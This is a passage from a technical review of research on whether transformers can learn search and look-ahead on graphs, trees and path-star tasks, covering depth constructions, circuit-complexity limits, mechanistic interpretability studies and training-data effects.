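| 2 | none yet | 1 to 2 |
| 3 | 1 to 2, and 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 1 to 3, and 3 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 1 to 5, and 5 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| 6 | none; the network finds 9 in the record and moves to 1 | |

The range doubles because every node's record grows at the same time. When node 1's record reaches node 5, node 5's record already reaches node 9. If the range grew by only one edge per layer, the work of layers 3 to 5 would take seven layers. On a path-star graph, six layers would be enough to choose the right branch out of several that are nine steps long. Layers 3 to 5 all perform the same operation, but a trained network would have to learn it separately in each one. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* had already reported that records of reachable nodes grow this way in small trained networks.

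Ma and Sojoudi also show why depth matters for even a single step. To follow an edge, the network has to match the edge's source to the current node and then read its destination, which is a different token. On dense graphs with *N* nodes, the product of the number of heads, width and numerical precision has to grow at least as fast as *N*<sup>2</sup> if the network has one layer. Growth of *N* log *N* is enough with two layers, because the first layer can copy each edge's source onto its destination token.

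The theorem is a limited guide to game trees. The test is yes or no, so the network doesn't look for the neighbour closest to the target. Ma and Sojoudi point out that the test alone guarantees neither shortest paths nor an exponential gain in search efficiency. The network also never compares values. In the leaf-value game, Max knows which endings each side contains, and the hard part is working out which of them Min will allow.

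The construction also needs unmasked attention, in which every token can attend to the whole prompt. Models like GPT-3 use masked attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the edges appear in random order, masking prevents the record for an early edge from using edges listed later, so the proof doesn't cover these models.

All of this assumes a new graph in every prompt. If the graph never changes, the weights can store which nodes lead to which others. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) proves that one layer with two heads is then enough to keep moving towards the target on any graph without cycles. Such a network looks up the answer instead of searching for it, much like a model that has memorised the 315 arrangements of the three-ply game.

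### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Ma and Sojoudi prove a separate theorem about training, for a two-layer model that performs ordinary depth-first search, picking an unvisited neighbour without checking whether it leads to the target. They build the first layer by hand and train only the weights that control where the second layer attends. The training data come from one small graph under every possible relabelling of its nodes. The walk on this graph visits several dead ends around a central node in turn.

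If the model starts from suitable weights and is trained with an idealised, continuous version of gradient descent, its moves converge to valid depth-first moves on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. In simulations with 16 nodes, the learned rule eventually made a valid move in all 64,325 test positions, drawn from 300 random graphs. In their discussion of related work, Ma and Sojoudi say that training can also reach the *k*-layer construction, but their theorem does not cover the layers that double the range.

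An experiment with trees shows how much the two questions can differ. In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) trained four-layer transformers on trees whose leaves are random zeros and ones. Each node above the leaves takes the majority value of its three successors, and the network has to give the value at the top. Every win-or-lose game is a special case of this kind of tree, because a majority of three acts as "and" if one input is fixed at 0 and as "or" if one input is fixed at 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

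| Levels | Leaves | Rule that only counts the ones | Trained on the top value | Trained on all subtree values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 99.96 |
| 4 | 81 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 99.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 77.2 |
| 6 | 729 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 68.7 |

Networks trained only on the top value did no better than a rule that counts the ones, and shuffling the leaves barely changed their accuracy. Adding tokens to mark where each subtree ends did not help. But when Liu and colleagues also trained the network to predict the value of every subtree at those tokens, it almost solved the trees with three and four levels. Shuffling the leaves of a four-level tree then cut the network's accuracy from 99.4% to 66.7%. Four layers were therefore enough to nearly solve these trees, but the networks trained only on the final answer had learned a shortcut.

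We would expect the sharp drop at five levels if a four-layer network could handle one level per layer. But the five-level trees also have three times as many leaves, and the number of training examples stayed at 20,000. At six levels, the network predicted only 53% of subtree values correctly. Most of those subtrees are small enough for four layers to handle, so a shortage of layers cannot fully explain the errors.

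### Adding an opponent

Stretches of a path can be joined because the searcher makes every choice. If node 5 is reachable from node 1, and node 9 from node 5, then node 9 is reachable from node 1. In a game, Max may be able to reach a good position only if Min cooperates, so the network would need to record what Max can force, not just which positions are reachable. It could list the endings that each of Max's plans leaves open, but the number of plans grows from 8 to 128 when the tree grows from three plies to five.

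Ma and Sojoudi don't consider games with an opponent, but the doubling trick does carry over to one kind. Suppose that on each turn a player can either stop the game at a stated value or let it continue. Max can stop at *a*, Min can then stop at *b*, and *x* is the value of whatever follows. The value of the whole is

$$\max(a,\min(b,x))$$

If Max can stop at *a* and then Min at *b*, and *a* is smaller than *b*, these two turns keep the result between *a* and *b*. If Max can stop at 3 and Min at 6, and then Max at 5 and Min at 9, the four turns keep the result between 5 and 6. Two numbers are enough to describe the combined effect of two neighbouring stretches of turns, however long they are. A network could therefore join neighbouring stretches in pairs, and would need about nine rounds of joining for a game of 1,000 turns.

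In a tree that branches on every turn, a stretch of play ends at many positions instead of one. The value at the top depends on the values of all those positions, so two numbers are no longer enough to summarise the stretch.

### Trees of unlimited depth

Some other method might still let a fixed number of layers evaluate branching trees of any depth. Complexity theory offers a conditional answer, based on the fact that a win-or-lose game tree is a Boolean formula, an expression built from "and" and "or". Positions where Max moves become "or", and positions where Min moves become "and". Leaf-value games contain the same problem. To check whether Max can secure at least 7 in the three-ply tree, we replace every ending of 7 or more with 1 and the others with 0. The left side is then (0 or 1) and (1 or 0), which equals 1, and the right side is (0 or 0) and (1 or 0), which equals 0.

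The argument compares two classes of problems, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when the number of levels is fixed and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. NC<sup>1</sup> allows the number of levels to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but limits each gate to two inputs. Every problem in TC<sup>0</sup> is also in NC<sup>1</sup>. Evaluating Boolean formulas is in NC<sup>1</sup> and is as hard as any problem there, because one can unroll any NC<sup>1</sup> circuit into a formula of polynomial size.

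Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC<sup>0</sup> if the number of bits it uses for each number is proportional to the logarithm of the prompt length. If TC<sup>0</sup> differs from NC<sup>1</sup>, no such transformer can evaluate win-or-lose trees of every size. *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (2024) draws this conclusion for transformers with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order in language models.

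The strength of the conclusion depends on the transformer's numerical precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the TC<sup>0</sup> limit to numbers far more precise than practical computers use. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that if the number of bits stays constant as prompts get longer, the transformer can no longer average over all positions accurately enough to count. It then belongs to a smaller class, AC<sup>0</sup>, whose circuits have no threshold gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, so with constant precision the limit holds without any unproved assumption.

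The result for the more generous precision assumes that TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup>, which is widely believed but unproven. Liu and colleagues noted in March 2026 that even proving that their majority trees are outside TC<sup>0</sup> would be a major advance. AI systems have settled many mathematical problems since then, but apparently not whether the two classes differ. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that OpenAI's models had produced by October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none with a title about separating the classes.

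In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about circuits that add and multiply numbers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof does not imply the corresponding statement for Boolean circuits and provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

An unconditional result exists for monotone threshold circuits, a weaker kind of circuit with no negative weights, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. Liu and colleagues recount that, for every depth *t*, evaluating some alternating tree with *t* levels takes exponentially many gates in a monotone circuit with only *t* − 1 levels. But transformers use negative weights, and ordinary threshold circuits can evaluate the same trees with far fewer levels, so one layer per tree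 level is not a minimum in general.

The conditional limit applies to a single network that has to handle trees of every size. It does not give the tree size at which a particular network fails, or how quickly the number of layers would have to grow as trees get larger. If a 96-layer model fails on a five-ply game, this limit cannot be the reason, because level-by-level backup needs only a few layers for a game that short.

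### Search spread over many tokens

A model that writes before it answers gets more serial steps. It could write the value of one decision point after another and finish with the first move. But *LED* (2026) notes that a transformer is still limited to TC<sup>0</sup> if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the prompt length. The number of levels in a full tree grows at the same rate, but one token per level cannot carry the thousands of values that a level may contain.

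Some of the strongest theoretical results on tree search concern this written kind, even where the terminology suggests otherwise. *Internal Tree Search Execution in Transformers*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses "internal" to mean that the model itself controls the search. In many systems, a separate program decides which branch to explore and when to go back, and calls the language model only for suggestions or scores. The paper constructs transformers that make these decisions themselves, comparing branches, recognising states they have already visited and backtracking.

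The training task is to predict the next entry in a written record of a correct search. The paper proves that, when the tree is given in full, a model with a low enough error on this task can also complete a search from its own output. This counts as explicit search under the definitions used here, because each forward pass chooses only the next entry and the record stores where the search has been.

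Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that a transformer with two attention heads can learn depth-first search without seeing examples of it. The model moves through a hidden tree one action at a time and receives a reward only if it reaches the goal. One head tracks which branches the model has already tried at the current node, and the other detects failure and triggers a step back. After training on trees of depth one and then two, the model also succeeds on deeper trees, because it can take more actions without needing more layers. It learns what a branch contains only by entering it, so its input contains no later positions that it could compare before moving.

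## What small transformers learn when trained on trees and graphs

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show which algorithm a trained network uses, but researchers can find out by examining the internals of a small enough network. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for such studies in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a network with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in binary trees, where each node has at most two children. Every tree had 16 nodes. The prompt listed the 15 edges in random order, then gave a leaf as the goal and finally the root, and the network had to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it reached 99.7% accuracy on 15,000 new ones, drawn from a set of possible trees far too large to memorise.

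The first step is usually the hardest. If the root has two children, the network has to pick the one that leads to the goal before it has written anything, so it has to work out which one is right in a single forward pass.

### Climbing from the goal

The network solves most trees by backward chaining, which means starting at the goal and stepping back towards the root. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so the way up involves no choices. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2025) illustrates this with a tree whose root, node 4, has the children 8 and 13. The goal is node 9, and the correct path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9.

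| Layer | Edge found | Nodes recorded at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | 9 |
| 2 | 5 → 9 | 9, 5 |
| 3 | 2 → 5 | 9, 5, 2 |
| 4 | 8 → 2 | 9, 5, 2, 8 |
| 5 | 4 → 8 | 9, 5, 2, 8, 4 |

The network climbs the tree from the goal towards the root. The first layer copies each edge's parent onto the child's token and copies the goal to the last position in the prompt. In each later layer, the attention head selects the edge whose child is the most recently found node and copies that edge's parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. Six layers allow a climb of up to five edges. If the climb links the goal to the root through node 8, the network outputs 8.

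Probes support the account of the first layer. For a linear probe at the child's token, the F1 score for identifying the edge rose from 0.11 before the layer to 1.00 after it (F1 measures how accurate and complete a probe's answers are, and 1 is perfect). At the parent's token, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because masked attention prevents that token from attending to the child's, which comes later.

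To test the climb itself, the team used causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. Patching usually swaps in activations that should change the answer, while causal scrubbing swaps in activations that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. The hypothesis here was that the head in layer *ℓ* passes on the node *ℓ* − 1 edges above the goal, and nothing else that matters. The team therefore replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that position. On paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance, which is good evidence for what the heads pass on as well as for their importance.

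### Paths longer than five edges

A 16-node tree can contain a path of 15 edges, but the longest climb covers only five. For paths longer than that, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the results at tokens that have no other use, such as commas, or at tokens whose information an earlier layer has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens.

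Each register token tends to start its climb from the same node in every tree. At one position, for example, the climb usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the edge list. The goal comes after the edge list, so these climbs can't depend on it, and the stretches of path they find may not be useful. If the last position holds the stretch from B down to the goal, and a register token holds the stretch from A down to B, a late layer can join the two into a path from A to the goal.

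A probe could read the expected stretches from the register tokens after the fourth layer with an F1 score of 0.93. The team then replaced the activations at these tokens with ones from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little on paths of five, and a clear effect on longer paths. That pattern is expected if the network needs the stored stretches only when the main climb doesn't cover the whole path. The stretches do not explain all of the network's success on long paths, and the study did not identify the exact circuit that joins them.

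The last two layers also make a simple one-step check that favours children of the current node that are not leaves. Every edge, except those that leave the current node, lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. For most nodes the two effects roughly cancel. A leaf is never a parent, so its score only falls. The edge from the current node to a child doesn't lower the child's score, so that score rises if the child has children of its own. Probes for the current node's children scored 0 after the fourth layer, 0.48 after the fifth and 0.98 after the sixth. The evidence for this check is weaker than for the climb, because it comes from probes and from reading the weights, without a causal test.

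Unless the goal is the next node, a leaf can't be on the path, so the check correctly rules it out. The check doesn't help when both children lead further down, but long paths in a 16-node tree leave little room for such choices. A path of 12 edges uses 13 nodes, leaving three for all the side branches. High accuracy on long paths is therefore weaker evidence of deep search than it appears.

The analysis also covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although training used shuffled lists. Preliminary observations on other edge orders suggested similar mechanisms that use different register tokens.

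### What training on the whole path contributes

Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the experiment after removing a statistical bias from the tree generator. They also found that the released code scored individual tokens, although the original paper describes its accuracy as the share of whole paths that were correct. Their network got 99.9% of whole paths right, and they confirmed the backward-chaining account.

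A network with only two layers and no feed-forward parts reached 54% when writing the path from root to leaf, but 99.7% when writing the same path from leaf to root. Going from leaf to root, each step requires looking up one parent, and the text already written records the progress. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs one-layer transformers that can handle both directions, but they produce the root-to-goal path in two stages, starting with the backward path. The six-layer network cannot do this because it must choose the first node below the root before it writes anything else.

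Training on whole paths helped the network in another way, because each path includes predictions at every distance from the goal, and those near the end need only a step or two of climbing. Maltoni and Ferrara argue that this acts as a curriculum, in which the network learns short climbs first and builds longer ones on them. When they trained networks to answer only yes or no to whether the root was connected to the leaf, the networks learned the task only if the generator left a bias they could exploit.

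In a related task, a network had to decide whether a conclusion followed from five if-then rules, each linking two letters. An early version had such a bias. Its negative examples contained one more distinct letter than the positive ones, so a two-layer network learned to answer correctly by counting letters. With a better example generator, even a six-layer network trained on 150,000 examples only memorised them and did little better than guess on new ones.

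A network that outputs only the first move of a game has no easy later steps to learn from, unless the training set includes shallow games or the values of positions inside the tree. If the network fails on such a game, the cause may be the training signal rather than the number of layers. The majority-tree experiments in the previous section support this, since a four-layer network nearly solved trees with four levels once training included the value of every subtree.

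### Searching from every node at once

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues trained networks to output only the next node on the way to a goal. They used directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents, so working backwards from the goal also involves choices. The main networks had six layers with one attention head each, used unmasked attention and received graphs of up to 41 nodes.

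The study measures a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, which is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest rival path from the start, whichever is shorter. The rival path matters because a network can also find the right branch by following all the others to their ends.

The trained networks store, at each node's token, a record of which other nodes it connects to, and extend all the records in parallel. In each layer, attention joins records that meet at a shared node, a process the researchers call path merging. Ma and Sojoudi's construction, which doubles the range at each layer, works the same way. The trained networks were less efficient, and only about 70 to 85% of their merges used the longest records available. Greater efficiency was unnecessary because six layers were more than enough for graphs of this size.

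To recover this algorithm, the researchers worked backwards from the output of a single forward pass. They changed the attention weights in the last layer one at a time and marked those that affected the prediction. They did the same in earlier layers, marking weights that affected either the prediction or an operation already marked. They then renamed nodes or blanked out token positions to find which parts of the prompt each marked operation depended on. Finally, they rebuilt the computation from the first layer upwards, keeping an operation only if earlier layers supplied the information it needed and its result reached the output.

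An example counted as explained by path merging if the last token received every node on the correct path through an unbroken series of merges. Path merging explained 92 to 99% of examples in the network trained on the full range of lookaheads, and at most 5% in an untrained network.

That makes the method specific to trained networks, but a network can meet the criterion without solving the problem. A network trained on simple random graphs met it on 88% of problems with a lookahead of five but solved only about a quarter of such problems. Evidently, all the nodes on the correct path can reach the last token without the network picking the right branch. Saparov and colleagues also acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may operate alongside path merging.

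Records can grow towards the goal or towards the start. One network worked backwards from the goal, like the tree network. Each node on the path first copied from the node one step closer to the start, then from the node two steps closer and, by the fourth layer, from the node four steps closer. A second network, trained on lookaheads of up to 12, seemed to mix the two directions. The researchers suspect that the direction depends on the initial random weights.

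Transformers trained on other tasks can learn algorithms other than backward chaining, so a new task needs its own analysis. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that transformers trained to find shortest paths choose their steps using distances between learned embeddings, the vectors that represent parts of the graph, and do not climb one level per layer.

### How the training data change the algorithm

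Transformers with the same six-layer design learned very different things when trained on different graphs. The table gives their percentage accuracy on new problems. "Random" graphs come from a generator that ignores shortcuts, "star" graphs are path-star graphs, and "balanced" graphs spread their lookaheads evenly.

| Trained on | Random graphs | Star graphs | Balanced, lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 14 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
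|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The network trained on random graphs would have scored 99% on an ordinary test with the same kind of graph. Its accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of five because such problems were rare in its training data. The 49% in the last column is no better than guessing, since a 41-node graph has room for only two branches of 20 steps. The network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not much longer ones.

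Shortcuts can remain even when the lookaheads are spread evenly. If a generator only attaches several chains to the start, the start is the only node without a parent, and every other node has exactly one. A network could exploit both regularities. The balanced generator therefore adds a chain that leads into the start, then extra nodes with random parents and children, some of which have many connections.

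Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found that problems can also be too hard to learn from. They trained two-layer transformers to predict which pairs of nodes in a 20-node graph are connected. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but almost never got a whole graph right if it consisted of two separate ten-node chains.

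Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3<sup>*L*</sup> steps apart, and that this limit is exact when the weights are non-negative. The range triples at each layer because attention can match two nodes whose neighbourhoods overlap and then copy one node's neighbourhood to the other. Two layers can cover the nine steps of a ten-node chain, so the networks that failed this test had enough layers to pass it.

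The training graphs caused the problem. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the network to link them step by step, it can still get the right answer with a cruder rule that nodes with many edges are probably connected. Training on graphs beyond the network's range therefore reinforces this rule. When the researchers removed those graphs from the training data, a standard two-layer transformer learned to handle the separate chains. But training distances can also be too short. One-layer networks trained only on distances of up to two steps failed at three, although three was within their range.

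Saparov and colleagues improved learning by adding more long problems, and Ye and colleagues by removing the longest. The results are compatible because the six-layer networks could handle the added problems, while the longest problems exceeded what the two-layer networks could handle. For game trees, this suggests training on many depths up to the greatest that the network could plausibly handle, and few beyond it.

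### Why larger graphs stayed hard

Even with better data, training failed more often on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of increasing size, with 14 random initialisations for each size. As the maximum size rose towards 50 nodes, the share of networks that learned the training problems fell almost to zero. A shortage of layers is unlikely to be the cause, because eight layers are enough to search 33 steps ahead in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, while two equally long branches in a 50-node graph can have at most 24 steps each.

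Making the networks larger didn't help either. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, the team compared networks of 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters. The larger ones reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no clear effect on how long they took to get past it. Networks with masked attention and rotary position encoding, which are closer to current language models, had the same difficulty, as did networks that received the edges as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

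Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier but did not remove the problem. In one version, the networks had to continue a depth-first search from a list of the nodes visited so far. Three layers were enough to learn this, but the networks still had difficulty with larger graphs. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation.

Another version split each step in two. The networks first selected a visited node that had an unvisited child, then named one of its unvisited children. They did well at selecting the node but poorly at naming the child in large graphs. Naming the child only requires finding an edge to an unvisited node, with no look-ahead, so search depth can't be the only difficulty.

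These were small networks trained from scratch on one task. Where they failed, adding parameters did not help within the range tested. Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger models, curriculum training or networks that reuse their layers would succeed.

### Maps of mazes

Some of the earliest results came from mazes. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained networks to write the shortest path through a maze, given a list of its open connections. Their best network solved 82% of new six-by-six mazes exactly. It reached the target in 99%, but only 84% of its paths avoided crossing walls. Its first step, when the least of the path was already written, was correct 87% of the time, compared with 98% for a randomly chosen step along the path. Linear probes could reconstruct most of the maze from the activations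 at a single token, but the study did not test whether the network used this information.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports a causal test on two six-layer networks, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Attention heads in the first layer combined the two ends of each connection at the semicolon that followed it, much as the tree network joins parent and child. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, to find the features that represented individual connections. Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make a network draw its path through the wall. Removing connections worked less well. The experiments show that the networks build and use a map of the maze, but they don't show how the networks search it.

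### Finding a goal and comparing values

In all of these tasks, the prompt specifies the path's endpoint. A network that works backward from the endpoint can find the right first move without assessing any alternative. Ma and Sojoudi remark that path-finding on trees largely doesn't require genuine search, because at most one path connects any two nodes.

In the tree from Maltoni and Ferrara, four edges are enough to show that node 8 is the right first step: 4 → 8, 8 → 2, 2 → 5 and 5 → 9. The experimenter can rearrange everything below node 13 without changing the answer, as long as the goal stays where it is. But if the edits moved the goal, a network that chains backward from it would get a perfect *D*. Moving the goal to node 3, below 13, changes the correct first step, while moving it to node 7, below 8, does not, and the network would answer correctly in both cases. Its answer would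 depend on a distant node in the right way, even though the network never compares 8 with 13.

Path merging in general graphs collects information about competing branches, because every node has a record. But the network only has to find which branch contains the goal, not decide whether one reachable outcome is better than another.

The leaf-value game requires that comparison. In the three-ply tree used earlier, the left side has the pairs (1, 8) and (7, 2), and the right side has (6, 5) and (9, 4). Proving that left is better takes at least four leaves, so no single chain from leaf to root is enough. The 8 and the 7 show that Max can get at least 7 on the left whatever Min does, and the 6 and the 5 show that Min can hold Max to 6 on the right. A network could trace back from one leaf, but it would first have to select the right one. If it always started from the largest, here the 9, it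 would pick the wrong side.

Even this game needs edits on both sides. Suppose a network correctly computes the left side's value, ignores the right side, and chooses left whenever that value is above 6.5. On the worked tree, it would give the correct move before and after all twelve swaps within a side, because both swaps that change the correct move are on the left and no swap can make the right side worth more than 6. Raising the 6 to 7.5 would reveal the error, since the right side would then be worth more than the left side's 7, but the network would still choose left. Raising the 9 by the same amount is a suitable control because it doesn't change the correct move.

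*ListOps* (2018) is an existing task with values on the leaves of a tree. It consists of nested expressions such as [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0], which equals 9, and its operations also include medians and sums. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) uses it alongside formulas made of "and", "or" and "not". A network can solve the expression above without computing the inner MIN, because no digit is larger than 9. *The Neural Data Router* (2021) therefore uses a version in which an expression of a given depth requires computation to that depth. In ListOps the network must find the value of the whole expression, whereas in a game it must choose a move. An experimenter could turn ListOps into a game by keeping only MAX and MIN, alternating them by level, and asking which argument of the outermost MAX has the highest value.

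## Whether transformers discover look-ahead without being shown it

The networks in the previous section had help in learning to search. Some wrote out whole paths, so much of their training consisted of easy last steps, and others saw short problems alongside long ones. A model gets no such help if it has to name only the first move and every training problem is equally deep. Most experiments on this case use path-star graphs, where the model has to find the branch that leads to the target. In this small example, the start is node 7 and the target is node 9:

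| First node | Second node | End node |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 31 |
| 25 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 40 | 16 |

The prompt lists the nine edges in random order, followed by the start and the target. The right first step is 25, but nothing near the start indicates this. Nodes 12, 25 and 3 each appear in two edges, one with the start and one with the next node on the branch. The branches are equally long and the node numbers are random.

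If the experimenter swaps the end nodes 9 and 31, the correct first step becomes 12, even though no edge touching 7, 12, 25 or 3 changes. As with the trees in the previous section, a model can find this step by working back from the target, without comparing branches.

### A shortcut that training supplies

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the task to expose a weakness in teacher forcing, the usual way of training language models. Under teacher forcing, the model's input for each prediction contains the correct earlier nodes, even if the model would have written different ones. If a model is learning to write the whole path 7, 25, 18, 9, its input already includes 25 when it has to predict 18, so it only needs to find the edge that leads on from 25. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do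 arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues. The cheat doesn't work for predicting 25, because three edges leave the start.

In their account, the cheat also makes the first step harder to learn. Predicting nodes 18 and 9 could have taught the network to work back from the target. Once the network uses the cheat to predict them perfectly, they provide no further training signal. It then has to learn the entire method from the first node, where the signal is all or nothing. If the method takes four successive look-ups and the network could try ten kinds of look-up at each stage, only one of the 10,000 combinations works, and a combination with one mistake scores no better than one with four.

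The experiments used a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs until it fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models wrote the right path about as often as they would have by picking a branch at random. Bachmann and Nagarajan then supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first node. The models followed that branch to its end almost every time, except on graphs with many branches, where training was difficult.

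Reversing the path solved the problem even for models trained from scratch, since each node is then one look-up away from the previous one. A second remedy, teacherless training, replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless token, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was so hard that in most settings the models could not fit even the training data. On some of the easier graphs, however, they solved new examples, and they learned the nodes nearest the target first without being told to work backwards.

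### Too much supervision

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, agrees that the cheat absorbs the training signal but disputes that next-token prediction is at fault. Frydenlund argues that a network needs practice on smaller versions of the problem, and that the standard task prevents this practice by revealing too much. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) had already proved that a transformer with masked attention can represent a solution. The 2025 experiments test whether a transformer can learn it.

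They used eight-layer networks, a constant supply of new graphs and five random initialisations per setting. On the unmodified task, the networks failed even with two branches of four steps each. Several changes made small versions of the task learnable, and the example graph shows how each could supply an easier problem:

| Change to training | Easier problem in the example |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some of the earlier nodes | Predict 18 without seeing 25, by stepping back once from 9 |
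| Name any node on the branch as the target | Find 25 when the target is 18 |
| Mix branches of different lengths | Find the first node when the target is closer to the start |
| Rank all the remaining nodes of the path at each step | Predict 18 and 9 at the same time as 25 |
| Attach side branches, then test on plain path-star graphs | Choose at a fork closer to the target |

The second and third changes leave the cheat available, so preventing it can't be necessary. Masked attention also causes part of the difficulty, because it stops the network from using later edges when it processes earlier ones. The networks could learn the original task when the prompt listed each branch's edges in their order along the branch, even though edges from other branches were still mixed in.

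Another experiment suggests that the hard part is tracing a branch from one end to the other, not choosing which branch to take. Before writing the path, the networks had to write out the first node of every branch paired with its end node, which required no choice between branches. They identified both sets of nodes correctly but usually failed to pair them, and they learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs.

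None of the changes worked reliably as the branches became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund also cautions against treating the task as a stand-in for search in general, or using it to rank new planning methods. Results on the task depend heavily on details of the setup. For example, in a setting close to the original, naming any node as the target succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

Changing what the network predicts can also help. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), a two-layer network trained to predict two tokens at a time attended first to the end node and then to the node before it. A network trained to predict one token at a time did not. Each branch of the graph had only two steps, so the correct first node was next to the target, but an eight-layer network trained on longer branches showed the same pattern. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion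 Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five branches for diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in varying orders. Of eight runs that differed only in their random seed, some succeeded and others never learned the task.

### How deep a strategy models discover

*The Depth Ceiling*, published in April 2026, removes the cheat by having the model output only the first node. Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length, so that it could not build up from shorter problems. They count each edge on a branch as a step, so the example above is a three-step problem. Tracing the branch back takes two look-ups, from 9 to 18 and from 18 to 25, and the network must also detect that 25 is next to the start. The shortest branches they use have three steps, because two-step branches need no look-ahead.

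For each branch length, they used graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. They moved on to longer branches if a model beat chance on at least one of these graphs, by the strict significance test described earlier. The table shows how many branches the graphs had when each model succeeded after training.

| Model | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | not tried | not tried |
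| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | all | none | not tried | not tried |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | all | all | none | not tried |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | all | 3, 4, 5, 10 | none | not tried |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | all | all | 4, 5 | none |
| GPT-4o | all | all | 2, 3, 5, 10 | none |

Most successes had a skill close to 1, and failures were close to 0. Training went through two stages. The models first learned to name some neighbour of the start, which is no more accurate than guessing the branch. They then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. When the small transformer stayed at chance, it also memorised the training graphs. With ten branches, it did not even complete the first stage. Giving it 16 or 32 layers instead of eight, or making it wider, did not get it past three steps.

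These results fit the earlier failures better than they first appear to. Bachmann and Nagarajan measured first-node accuracy on four-step branches, the same length as in Frydenlund's smallest graphs. The small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* also failed at that length, even though it had no later nodes to use for cheating. Leaving the later nodes out of training prevents this cheating, but the model also loses anything it could have learned from them.

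Xu and colleagues conclude that scale adds breadth more than depth, since going from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o gained only two steps. But the comparison does not isolate size, because the larger models also had far less training data. The small transformer had 100,000 examples, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models 10,000, the 32-billion-parameter models 2,000 and GPT-4o just 100. The researchers doubt that more data would help much, because performance collapses from one length to the next and more data did not raise the limit for the open models.

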